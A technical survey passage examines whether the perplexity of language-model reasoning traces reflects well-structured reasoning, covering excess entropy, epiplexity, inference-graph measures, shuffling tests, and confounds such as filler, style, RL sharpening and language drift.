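Researchers in physics and mathematics faced this problem long before language models. In *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008) describe how their field first developed measures of randomness, such as the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the previous symbols. By definition, these measures do not capture organisation. A more recent taxonomy, *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), also says that entropy measures capture randomness strongly and regularity only indirectly.

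One alternative is excess entropy, which measures how much information the past of a sequence shares with its future:

$$E = I(\text{past};\,\text{future}) = \sum_{L=1}^{\infty}\big[h(L) - h\big]$$

Here *h*(*L*) is the uncertainty about the next symbol for an observer who knows only the *L* − 1 symbols before it, and *h* is the uncertainty that remains with an unlimited past. The sum adds up the extra uncertainty at each memory length. Independent flips give a sum of 0 however biased the coin is, because memory doesn't help. The copied bits give 1.5 bits if the observer has to work out where the pairs begin. One bit is for the position within the pair, and the other half bit is an average, because the past determines the next bit half the time.

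The table compares several binary sequences. Crutchfield and Feldman give the entropies for all of them except the biased coin and the copied bits, whose entropies follow from the same formula.

| Sequence | Perplexity | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2.00 | 0 |
| Coin with 95% heads | 1.22 | 0 |
| Every second bit copies the fair bit before it | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| One 16-bit block, repeated forever | 1.00 | 4 |
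| Fair bits, except that 1 always follows 0 | 1.59 | 0.25 |
| Random, but 1s occur only in runs of even length | 1.59 | about 0.9 |
| Two fair bits, then a third that is 1 only if they differ | 1.59 | about 2 |

The three sequences at the bottom have the same perplexity but very different amounts of memory. The regularity in the last one is also easy to miss. Neighbouring pairs of bits look like fair coin flips, with a perplexity of 2, and the pattern shows up only when at least three bits in a row are considered.

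Excess entropy doesn't measure how good the reasoning is either. The repeated block scores highest in the table because an observer who knows the past can tell which of 16 positions comes next. Any sequence with a period of *p* symbols has an excess entropy of log<sub>2</sub> *p*, whatever the symbols are, so a long repeated paragraph would score higher than a short one.

*Information-related complexity* (2013) describes a related measure, statistical complexity, as the minimum information an observer must track to predict the sequence as well as possible. To compute it, we group all pasts that lead to the same predictions and take the entropy of the groups. In the sequence where 1 always follows 0, the observer only has to remember whether the last symbol was 0, which it is a third of the time. This takes 0.92 bits of memory, although the past and future share only 0.25 bits. *Computational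 Mechanics* proves that statistical complexity is never smaller than excess entropy.

Feldman and colleagues found no universal relation between randomness and structure that would let perplexity serve as a rough measure of structure. They plotted excess entropy, which measures structure, against entropy rate, which measures randomness, for chaotic maps, cellular automata, magnetic spin systems, Markov chains and small finite-state machines. The plots for different systems were not even similar in shape. According to *Statistical Measures of Complexity*, entropy and structure are "more or less independent" except at the extremes of perfect order and perfect randomness.

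These measures are difficult to apply to a chain of thought because the theory assumes an endless sequence whose statistics stay the same over time, while a trace is short and its ending differs from its beginning. They are more useful for showing what perplexity leaves out than for replacing it.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset *X* within a time limit *T*. The best program *P*\* is the one that minimises its own length plus the expected surprisal of the data:

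$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

The length of the best program, *S<sub>T</sub>*, is the epiplexity, which represents the structure that the observer can extract. The remaining surprisal, *H<sub>T</sub>*, looks random to that observer, and perplexity reflects only this part.

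Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how they learn. The simpler estimate is the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. On random data the loss never falls, and on a trivial pattern it falls at once and then stays flat, so the area is small in both cases. The area is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. A more rigorous method is to train one model on text sampled from another and add up the divergence between them, but this is typically 2 to 10 times slower.

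In one experiment, a language model had to predict the state of a cellular automaton after 48 updates from its initial state. Each automaton was a row of 64 binary cells, and each cell changed according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 15 produces periodic behaviour, which the model learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the output looked completely random and the model made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high even though a fair amount of entropy remained. The rule 54 data therefore had more structure to learn than the rule 15 data, even though they were harder to predict.

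A chess experiment is closer to the question about reasoning because it changed only the order of the material. One version listed each game's moves and then the final board position. The other put the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. This order was harder to predict, but the models extracted more structure from it. Finzi and colleagues had expected this because they thought working backwards from the board requires a deeper representation of the position. With little computing power the gap disappeared, presumably because the models learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

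Epiplexity measures something different from excess entropy. The copied bits have much higher excess entropy than the biased coin, but both sequences have low epiplexity because a very short program can describe either one. Epiplexity also depends on the observer. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator comes from a short program and a short seed, yet an observer without the seed can't tell it from noise and has almost nothing to learn from it. An encrypted proof would also look like noise to a scorer without the key.

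The main limitation of epiplexity for reasoning traces is that it describes whole datasets. Researchers could train a new model on a large collection of traces and estimate how much structure it learned, but they couldn't tell from the result which traces were well organised. Finzi and colleagues also stress that the measure doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

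### Stock phrases in real traces

Direct studies of traces support premise 2 in the weakest sense of "structured". *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning tokens into structural and organic tokens. Structural tokens belong to recurring phrases, such as "let us verify" and "Wait, hold on", that organise the reasoning but contain little information about the problem. Organic tokens carry the specific content, such as equations and intermediate results.

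They found the recurring phrases with the kind of algorithm that builds a tokenizer's vocabulary, letting it merge frequent multi-word sequences into single units. They then measured entropy in 10,000 traces by QwQ-32B, using the same model as the scorer. The phrases covered 15.2% of token positions, and tokens outside them had an average entropy of 1.27 bits. After a phrase's first token, entropy was 33% lower in two-token phrases and 79% lower in phrases of 16 or more tokens, but three-token phrases showed no reduction. Some of the reduction comes from the method itself, since frequent phrases are usually easy to complete.

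These figures imply that padding can lower perplexity considerably. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1.27 bits, or a perplexity of 2.41. Adding 50 tokens from long stock phrases, at 0.27 bits each, adds no claim or inference but lowers the perplexity to about 1.91, if we ignore the phrases' less predictable opening tokens.

Zhao, Land and colleagues report more recovery and verification phrases in correct traces, and more repeated hedging and unresolved counterarguments in incorrect ones. Both kinds of phrase can be highly predictable, so perplexity averaged over tokens doesn't distinguish verification from repeated hedging.

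### Measuring the graph of inferences

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) measures organisation in the stronger sense. The researchers used language models to extract each claim in reasoning traces on grid puzzles, along with the earlier claims it follows from. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. The benchmark covers 21 kinds of puzzle, but the paper demonstrates the resulting graphs on only one, Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees.

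Their main measure is reasoning-flow efficiency. The calculation starts with equal weight on every claim that has no premises. Each claim passes its weight on to the claims that follow from it, in equal shares. The total weight passing through each claim, as a share of the weight passing through all of them, gives a distribution with an entropy *H*<sub>str</sub>. If the graph has |*V*| claims and a minimal statement of the solution needs |*C*\*| claims, the efficiency is

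$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H_{\text{str}}}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

Suppose four independent premises all support one conclusion, which is the solution. Half of the total weight passes through the conclusion and an eighth through each premise, so the efficiency η is 0.14. Higher values mean that the weight is concentrated on fewer claims, which Berdoz and colleagues interpret as more focused reasoning. In one of their examples, a model solved the same puzzle twice, with an efficiency of 0.059 for the diffuse trace and 0.362 for the focused one.

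η barely correlated with token count (−0.05), so longer traces were neither more nor less focused. It correlated positively with the share of correct claims (0.33 or 0.37, depending on the analysis). Two simpler measures, the number of claims and the number of tokens, correlated negatively with claim accuracy (−0.67 and −0.58), mainly because harder puzzles lead to longer traces and more errors.

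η itself should be interpreted with caution. The formula gives 0 for any unbranched chain of claims leading to a single conclusion, even if every step is necessary, because the same weight passes through every claim. The graphs also contain errors. The researchers inspected 200 extracted inferences by hand and judged 75.5% fully correct, although η varied by only 1.9% across six extraction models. The correlations do not directly test perplexity, but they show that traces with the same outcome can differ a great deal in how their claims fit together.

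*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing premise 2. Its system, CoT2Graph, splits a trace into steps and uses a language model to label the relation between each pair, for example as inference, background knowledge or repetition. A neural network then predicts whether the final answer is correct from the graph alone, without the text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its predictions were right for 64.8% to 70.5% of traces, depending on which model wrote them. A simple length-based baseline reached 57.6% to 65.9%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the arrangement of steps carries some information of its own.

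Banfi and colleagues also used the graph to choose the best of five traces for each of 600 questions from another benchmark, and compared this with choosing the trace with the lowest average token entropy. The correlation between the two methods was only −0.16. Choosing by graph gave 54.5% correct answers, and combining the methods gave 56.1%. If predictability measured structure well, we would expect the methods to agree much more. The evidence is indirect because the graph score estimates the chance of a correct answer, not the amount of structure. It also comes from a single model.

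The graph is also a poor guide to errors within a step. A version of the network that labelled individual steps recognised about two thirds of the redundant ones but only 8% of those with an internal error, such as a wrong calculation. A trace can therefore contain false claims even if its graph of inferences is well formed.

### The shuffling test

Perplexity is easier to defend if researchers use it to compare versions of the same trace. They keep the scorer, the question and the text fixed, put the steps in random order and measure how much the perplexity rises. In terms of NLL per token, the rise is

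$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\ln s(y_\pi \mid x)\big] + \ln s(y \mid x)\Big)$$

where *s* is the scorer, *y* is the original trace of *N* tokens, and *y<sub>π</sub>* is the same trace with its steps in the random order *π*. Style, vocabulary and length are the same on both sides, so they can't explain the difference. A positive Δ means that the scorer's predictions depend on the order of the steps.

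This test works for the two simple sequences. Shuffling the biased coin's flips leaves their perplexity at 1.22. For the copied bits, suppose the scorer gives each correct copy a probability of 0.99, which makes the original perplexity 1.42. After shuffling, about half of the supposed copies are wrong and the perplexity rises to 4.48. The test also works for the repeated line, since shuffling 50 identical lines changes nothing.

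The result depends on what we shuffle. If we shuffle the copied bits but keep each pair together, the perplexity stays the same, because no pair depends on any other. Shuffling whole steps of a trace likewise doesn't detect any dependence within a step.

Perplexity can also depend on the order of steps when no inference connects them. Numbered headings and words such as "next" and "finally" make a shuffled text more surprising even if its steps are unrelated, and so does alphabetical order in a list. Researchers can remove such markers before shuffling. They can also compare reorderings that preserve the inferences with ones that break them. Suppose a café has 3 boxes of 4 cakes and 2 boxes of 5 pies, and a trace works out "3 × 4 = 12", then "2 × 5 = 10", then "12 + 10 = 22". Swapping the two multiplications breaks no inference, but moving the addition to the front puts it before both of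 its premises. If only the second change raises the perplexity much, the scorer is probably responding to the inferences rather than to a conventional order.

Checking where perplexity rises also helps. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal tokens and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity those tokens account for. In the café trace, perplexity should rise mainly at the "12" and "10" that now appear without explanation. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses a related manipulation, removing steps instead of reordering them.

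Another option is LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that gives more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), it ranked reasoning formats less well than ordinary perplexity did, possibly because the traces were short.

Shuffling a structured trace may raise its perplexity only slightly. If the scorer can't follow a proof because the notation is unfamiliar, the shuffled version will be about as surprising as the original. Shuffling can also cause a large rise when the reasoning is invalid. If a trace says "3 × 4 = 13" and then "13 − 5 = 8", swapping the lines puts the subtraction before the line that produces the 13, and the perplexity can rise just as it would for the correct calculation.

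## What else lowers the perplexity of reasoning

If the perplexity of a model's reasoning falls from 1.50 to 1.30 after training or a change of format, the reasoning may have become better organised. The fall could also come from added text that is easy to predict, a style that the scorer predicts well, or more repetition. There is evidence for all of these, and in most cases a further measurement can tell them apart.

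### Fourteen formats for the same problems

The best evidence in favour of perplexity comes from *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, which compares ways of writing out solutions to find the best one for teaching a model. The researchers prepared 14 versions of the GSM8K training set, with the same grade-school problems but solutions in different formats. Some versions gave only the answer, while others contained one or two sentences of explanation, a long unrestricted solution, a plan and its execution, or a Python program. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote nearly all the solutions, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on each version separately and tested it on new GSM8K problems and five altered or harder sets.

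They also measured the perplexity of each version under the small model before it was fine-tuned. This is a kind of reference-scored perplexity that compares formats instead of models. Formats with lower perplexity generally led to higher accuracy. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.82. Ranking the formats by length gave only 0.31. For a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlations were 0.63 for perplexity and 0.24 for length.

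Part of the 0.82 correlation comes from two formats that contain no reasoning. Their perplexities were 91 and 59, compared with 6.8 or less for the other formats, and their accuracies were the lowest. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.73, which is still considerable and suggests that perplexity can be useful for choosing between formats.

The measure that the researchers themselves propose, intrinsic dimensionality, did better, with a correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one. It is the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model can learn a task to a given standard. To vary that number, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and adds the product of two thin matrices:

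$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad d_{\text{int}} = \min\{d : \text{training accuracy}(d) \geq \tau\}$$

If *W*<sub>0</sub> is 1,000 by 1,000, for example, *B* could be 1,000 by 2 and *A* 2 by 1,000. Training then adjusts 4,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers trained the larger model with 30 parameter counts *d* for each format and recorded the smallest count that raised training accuracy to the threshold *τ* of 63%. Python programs needed 1.5 million parameters, short explanations 3.9 million, and bare answers more than 5 billion. The idea is that a good format breaks a problem into steps the model can nearly do already, so a small adjustment is enough.

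The comparison between the two measures isn't quite even, because intrinsic dimensionality requires 30 training runs per format and the accuracy of the trained models, while perplexity requires neither. We should therefore expect intrinsic dimensionality to predict accuracy well.

The researchers suggest that perplexity works as well as it does here because text with a high probability under the base model can be learned with fewer changes to the model's parameters. If so, perplexity mainly measures how close a format is to what the model already writes. That is useful for choosing training data, but a format can be close to the model's usual output without being well structured.

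Closeness doesn't always help either. The researchers repeated the comparison with four formats on puzzles that involve rotating coloured cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles. This time, overall accuracy rose with perplexity across the formats, the reverse of the expected order. Bare answers had the highest perplexity (15.43) and accuracy (49.8%), while Gemma's full explanations had the lowest (1.60 and 38.8%). A complete reversal of four items has a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance, so this is weak evidence about puzzles in general, but it shows that the GSM8K ranking need not carry over to other tasks.

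### Irrelevant steps

Three of the 14 formats were deliberately bad. The researchers made them by inserting 2, 4 or 8 steps from the solutions of other problems into the short explanations. These steps are fluent arithmetic but irrelevant to the question.

| Irrelevant steps | Perplexity, 4B model | Accuracy, 4B model | Perplexity, 1B model | Accuracy, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.73 | 32.6% | 4.89 | 8.7% |
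| 2 | 3.43 | 26.3% | 5.16 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 3.12 | 21.4% | 4.49 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 2.86 | 11.7% | 4.01 | 1.6% |

The first two irrelevant steps raised perplexity, as we would hope. Adding more lowered it, while accuracy kept falling. For the smaller model, solutions with eight irrelevant steps had a lower perplexity than the clean ones, although training on them gave less than a fifth of the accuracy.

As with the stock phrases in the previous section, easy tokens bring down the average. If a text has *N* tokens with a mean NLL of *h*, and we add *m* tokens with a mean of *s*, the new mean is

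$$\frac{Nh + ms}{N + m} = h + \frac{m}{N + m}(s - h)$$

The average falls whenever the new tokens are less surprising than the text has been so far.

The published results for the larger model show this. The total NLL per solution was 116 with no irrelevant steps, 494 with two, 775 with four and 1,315 with eight, so the text as a whole became much less probable each time. Dividing each increase by the increase in length gives the NLL per added token. The first two irrelevant steps added about 1.9 per token, well above the clean text's average of 1.2. Steps three and four added 1.4 per token, when the average had reached 1.7, and the last four steps added slightly less than 1.4. (The whole-text averages imply higher perplexities than the published ones, perhaps because the published figures use a different token count or averaging method, but they rise and fall in the same order.) Once a solution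 contains two irrelevant steps, the model presumably assigns a higher probability to further ones.

Adding filler text to the bare answers also lowered their perplexity, from 91 to 59, although the total NLL rose from 45 to 123. Accuracy barely changed, at 7.2% without the filler and 8.2% with it.

The total isn't a good substitute, though. It grows with almost any added text, useful or not, so a long and careful solution scores badly just for its length. Its correlation with accuracy across the 14 formats was −0.17.

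The study found a correlation of 0.82 across formats, but the relationship reversed completely among the three with irrelevant steps. Most of the formats differ in many ways at once, and on balance the model learned more from the familiar ones. The three with irrelevant steps differ only in the amount of padding, and among them, the lower the perplexity, the worse the format.

### Familiar style

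A scorer also gives low perplexity to text that resembles its own output. This may partly explain the gap between human and machine solutions in *RealMath-Eval*, mentioned earlier. The researchers collected 224 exam solutions by high-school students to 14 problems and had language models write another 224 for the same problems. They took the parts that had lost marks, split them into steps and computed the perplexity of each step under three scorers. By the paper's definition, each scorer's context contained only the preceding steps from the same part, which may be one reason the values are so high.

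| Scorer | Students' steps | Models' steps | Students' steps, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0 | 16.6 | 260.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 11.2 | 400.8 |
| InternLM3-8B | 10.6 | 6.5 | 79.6 |

Better quality doesn't seem to explain why the models' steps were more predictable. Expert graders rated the students' solutions slightly higher overall, placing 30% of them in the top band compared with 25% of the models'. The steps in the table all come from flawed passages, so the scorers assigned much lower perplexity to machine errors than to human ones.

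Some of the gap may arise because the scoring model is similar to the models that wrote the synthetic solutions. The gap is widest under Qwen3-8B, which wrote some of those solutions. It is much smaller under the other two scorers, but it remains.

To test whether presentation was responsible, the researchers had a language model rewrite the students' solutions like a textbook, with formal wording, standard notation and numbered steps, and told it to leave every calculation and mistake unchanged. The rewritten steps had higher perplexity than the originals under every scorer. If presentation explained the gap, their perplexity should have moved closer to that of the models' steps, so the researchers conclude that the reasoning itself is unfamiliar.

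This conclusion may be right, but the result also gives a reason to doubt it. The rewriting was supposed to change only the surface, yet it multiplied perplexity by about 3, 16 and 8 under the three scorers. Under Llama and InternLM, this effect is much larger than the difference between human and machine authors. Presentation clearly has a large effect on perplexity, and this rewriting seems to have moved the text into a style the scorers predict badly. The models' solutions were not rewritten in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the original gap would remain if both sets had the same style.

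Either way, a drop in perplexity after a change of format may not mean that the reasoning has improved. In the experiment, perplexity under Llama was 401 for the restyled steps and 25 for the students' original steps, so someone could present the originals as an improvement even though the mathematics is supposed to be identical.

### How reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Training can lower perplexity without changing the kind of text a model writes. In RLVR, the model samples several traces for a problem. Training then raises the probability of those with correct answers and lowers that of the others.

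GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, sets the size of each push by comparing a trace's reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 traces are correct, and a correct trace earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct trace an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole trace, so a stock phrase in a correct trace becomes more likely along with the calculation that solved the problem.

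Suppose a base model can write eight different traces for a problem, each ten tokens long and equally likely, and two of them lead to the right answer. The entropy over traces is ln 8, or 2.08, so the self-scored perplexity is exp(0.208), or 1.23. After training, the model writes each of the two correct traces 45% of the time and the other six 10% of the time between them. The entropy falls to 1.13 and the self-scored perplexity to 1.12. Accuracy has risen from 25% to 90%, but the eight traces are word for word the same as before, so none of them has become better structured.

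This is often called sharpening. In the example, sharpening doesn't affect reference-scored perplexity. The base model still gives every trace a probability of one in eight, so it scores the trained model's output at 1.23, the same as its own. If the base model had already favoured the two correct traces, with a probability of 0.25 each, the reference-scored value would fall too, from 1.21 to 1.16.

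Real models show the same fall in entropy. In the entropy-matching test from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLVR had an entropy of 0.22 on problems from AMC, another American mathematics competition, while the base model had about 0.47 at the same temperature. A fall of that size would noticeably lower self-scored perplexity even if each trace were no better.

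### Scoring the trained model with the base model

The same paper contains the AIME comparison described earlier, which is the best-known use of perplexity in this debate. The base model gave the trained model's responses fairly low perplexities, so the researchers called the responses "highly likely to be generated by the base model". They concluded from this and other experiments that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning.

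If this is right, a fall in perplexity after RLVR is weak evidence of structure, because the base model could already generate the traces. But a response with low perplexity may still be unlikely to be generated, because perplexity is an average over tokens. A model can also lower that average by copying parts of the question or by using more words to say the same thing, so a response could have low perplexity even if it contains a step that the base model would almost never take.

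For example, suppose the base model writes a response of 100 tokens with a mean NLL of 0.5. The total is 50 and the perplexity is 1.65. The trained model writes 90 tokens with the same mean NLL, then 10 tokens that express a new idea, with an NLL of 3.0 each, and then 200 tokens that restate the question and check the result, with an NLL of 0.05 each. The total is now 85, but the mean is only 0.28 and the perplexity is 1.33. The second response therefore looks more typical of the base model when judged by perplexity, even though the base model is e<sup>35</sup> (more than a quadrillion) times less likely to write it.

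That figure exaggerates the difference, since any long response has a tiny probability and many other wordings would express the same idea. The most surprising tokens would be more informative. The base model could plausibly have written the response if it gives every token a reasonable probability, but if it gives almost none to a few crucial tokens, the response contains something new that the average doesn't reflect.

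The researchers' other evidence is a partial reply, because it doesn't depend on perplexity. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Omni-MATH, RLVR raised the share of test problems solved at the first attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained model only 63.9%. The base model solved 23 AIME problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of them, so it wasn't just guessing.

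This is good evidence that the base model could reach the same answers, but it doesn't show that the model would have reached them through the same reasoning. The perplexity analysis was meant to establish that, but it covers only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

Lower entropy explains only part of the trained model's narrower range. When its entropy was matched to the base model's, it did slightly better over many attempts than before, but still solved fewer problems than the base model. The broader conclusion is still disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title, at least for training that follows a curriculum.

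### Language drift

In the cases so far, the base model can also predict the trained model's text easily. But reinforcement learning can also lead a model towards wording that is easy for the model itself to predict and harder for everyone else. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies how a model's reasoning moves away from ordinary human language. In one of its examples, a trained model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

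Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human text to the model's text, averaged over questions. It would therefore raise fixed-trace perplexity on reasoning written by people. Self-scored perplexity can't measure it, because the model scores only its own text.

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on how far the reasoning can drift as long as the answers don't get worse, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does set a limit, because it trains the model to reproduce given traces. The theorem covers only what training permits, not how far a model will actually drift.

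For evidence of that, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five RLVR runs and five SFT runs for each. Measuring drift directly would require the true distribution of human language, so they measured legibility instead. They cut each trace off at different points and gave the beginning, without the question, to three other small models. A trace counted as more legible the more often these models guessed the answer it went on to reach, correct or not.

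RLVR traces from Llama and Gemma were less legible than SFT traces. The difference, measured as an area under a curve, was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, and it remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of the models with similar accuracy. For Qwen, the difference was almost zero (0.02).

Sullivan and Koller explain the exception by how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems but tended to carry on afterwards and make up new questions, which spoiled its final answer. They attribute about two thirds of its improvement to learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started with very low accuracy and had to find new behaviour, which Sullivan and Koller suspect brought new wording with it. The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from three models on one dataset.

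They also replaced the outside readers with sibling models, which had the same starting point, data and training method but a different random seed. Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR were worse at following their siblings' traces than those trained by SFT (−0.17 and −0.09). Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction, so even a closely related scorer may not share the patterns of the model that wrote the trace.

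The study didn't measure perplexity, and legibility could fall for other reasons. For example, one trace may state its answer later than another, without using any strange language. The readers were also small models, with about a billion parameters or fewer. Still, the results fit the earlier equation for reference-scored perplexity, since RLVR can lower the author's entropy while raising its divergence from the scorer. Self-scored perplexity would then improve while other readers found the reasoning harder to follow.

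Text that is hard for others to understand may also help the model that wrote it. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which removing illegible passages from the traces of frontier models considerably harmed the models' performance.

### Longer traces and more confident predictions

More predictable reasoning sometimes goes with better results. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find the path with the lowest total weight through a layered graph with weighted links. The models had to write out partial paths with their running totals before answering.

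A program generated the training traces, so every statement in them was correct, and each longer path extended a partial path that was already there. What varied was the order in which the program explored the network:

- Layer by layer, which is the efficient method, with 33 steps on average.
- At random, with 43 steps.
- Depth first, with 58 steps. The program followed a path as far as possible and then backtracked, so it often had to revise earlier results.

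With the same number of training tokens, the models trained on depth-first traces were the most accurate, although their training data covered about a third fewer networks than that of the models trained on the efficient traces. With the same number of networks, their lead was larger. The models trained on random-order traces did worst.

Length alone doesn't explain this. Random-order traces were longer than the efficient ones and did worse. Alberghi and colleagues also padded the efficient traces to about 65 steps by repeating steps, which either made no difference or reduced accuracy.

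Accuracy did go together with confidence, which Alberghi and colleagues define as the average probability the model gives to the tokens it writes. (The inverse of self-scored perplexity is instead the geometric mean of these probabilities.) The depth-first models were more confident than those trained on the efficient traces, and the random-order models had low confidence. The researchers suggest that long traces of small, systematic steps are easier to learn from.

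This supports a link between predictability and successful reasoning, but predictability here reflects a specific kind of structure. The traces in all three groups were valid and built later results on earlier ones. The random ones were less predictable because nothing determined which path came next, so even a perfect model could not have predicted it with certainty.

This may also partly explain why the efficient traces were harder to predict than the depth-first ones. The program broke ties at random. When it worked layer by layer, it often had to choose among all the remaining links in a layer, while a depth-first search usually had only the few links leading from the current node. The next choice has an average surprisal of at least 3.0 with 20 equally good options, compared with 1.4 with 4. A fixed order within each layer would remove this unpredictability without changing any inferences.

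Confidence was higher on the longer traces, which backtrack, than on the efficient ones, which never need to revise a result. Someone looking for well-structured reasoning might prefer the efficient traces. In this case, confidence was the better guide to what the models could learn, but it did not measure economy or good overall planning.

### Controls

The simplest control is for filler. Suppose the fall in perplexity from 1.50 to 1.30 at the start of this section came from traces that grew from 200 to 400 tokens, while their total NLL rose from 81 to 105. The researchers mask every token in the new traces that copies the question, repeats an earlier line or belongs to a stock phrase. These 200 tokens have a total NLL of 22. The remaining 200 have a total NLL of 83 and a perplexity of 1.51, so the improvement disappears. For a fair comparison, the researchers should mask the old traces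 in the same way.

Researchers can control for style by having one model rewrite both the old and the new traces with the same instructions. Rewriting only one set, as in *RealMath-Eval*, leaves the two sets in different styles. Researchers should also use several scoring models, including some from families that had no part in writing or rewriting the text.

Researchers can control for sharpening by matching the two models' entropies, as above. This removes most of the difference in self-scored perplexity by design, so they then have to compare the models using a fixed scorer or accuracy. They can control for drift by asking outside readers to guess the answer from partial traces, as Sullivan and Koller did.

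Reporting self-scored and reference-scored perplexity together helps distinguish between the explanations, since they predict different combinations of the two. The table shows what we should expect from the arguments above when the base model is the fixed scorer. Nobody has tested all these predictions in a single experiment.

| Explanation | Self-scored perplexity | Perplexity under the base model | Further check |
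|---|---|---|---|
| More filler | Falls | Falls | The fall disappears when the filler is masked |
| More familiar style | May not change | Falls | The fall shrinks after the same rewriting of both sets |
| Sharpening | Falls | Stays the same or falls | The self-scored fall shrinks when entropy is matched |
| Language drift | Can fall | Rises | Outside readers guess the answer less often |
| Stronger dependence between steps | Can fall | Can fall | Shuffling the steps raises perplexity more than before |

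The last row uses the shuffling test from the previous section. The scorer has to be the same before and after training, because a sharpened model may react more strongly to any disturbance of its own text. Filler also affects this test, because shuffling a stock phrase along with its step changes little. Padding can therefore lower the average rise per token even when the real steps depend on each other as strongly as before.

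Several of these explanations can apply to the same training run, so it helps to estimate how much each contributes. Researchers could add restatements of the question to the old traces until they are as long as the new ones. If this alone lowers the perplexity from 1.50 to 1.35, only the further drop to 1.30 needs another explanation.

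## Predictability and coherence

Suppose the controls rule out filler, style, sharpening and drift, and the steps of a trace do depend on one another more than before. Premise 3, the inference from this dependence to good reasoning, still needs support. Coherence is the natural place to start, because a gap in the reasoning should make the next step harder to predict, which would raise perplexity. Perplexity can miss logical mistakes, since a mistake can be easy to predict.

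### An omitted step

Validity has two definitions in the work Lee and Hockenmaier survey. Researchers who study factual and common-sense reasoning usually call a step valid if the earlier steps entail it, or at least don't contradict it. Those who study mathematics and logic usually call a step valid if its calculation or inference is correct.

A valid step can still be incoherent, like the café line that used an unexplained 12. Lee and Hockenmaier give another example, in which they delete the third step of a correct trace. A reader could still deduce the fourth step from the question and the first two, but that step now relies on something the trace never states.

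In a word problem from *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for example, a class has 40 students and a tenth of them are absent. Three quarters of those present are in the classroom and the rest are in the canteen. A full solution finds 4 students absent, then 40 − 4 = 36 present, then 36 × 3/4 = 27 in the classroom, which leaves 9 in the canteen. Without the subtraction, no earlier step explains the number 36, although "36 × 3/4 = 27" is still true.

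Suppose a scorer gives "36" a probability of 0.9 when the chain of thought includes the subtraction that produces it, and 0.1 when it doesn't. Leaving out the subtraction then raises the surprisal of "36" from 0.11 to 2.30 nats, though a validity check would find no error.

How far the surprisal rises depends on the scorer. A strong model can work out 40 − 4 without seeing the step, and if it gives "36" a probability of 0.8, the surprisal is only 0.22. People also differ over what a trace has to spell out, and Lee and Hockenmaier consider judgements of coherence inherently subjective. For example, two annotation projects working on the same explanations disagreed on whether "A part of something is present in that something" was a necessary step. It is therefore reasonable for a measure of coherence to depend on the reader, but a scorer that fills gaps easily will assign low surprisal to a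 trace that a student couldn't follow.

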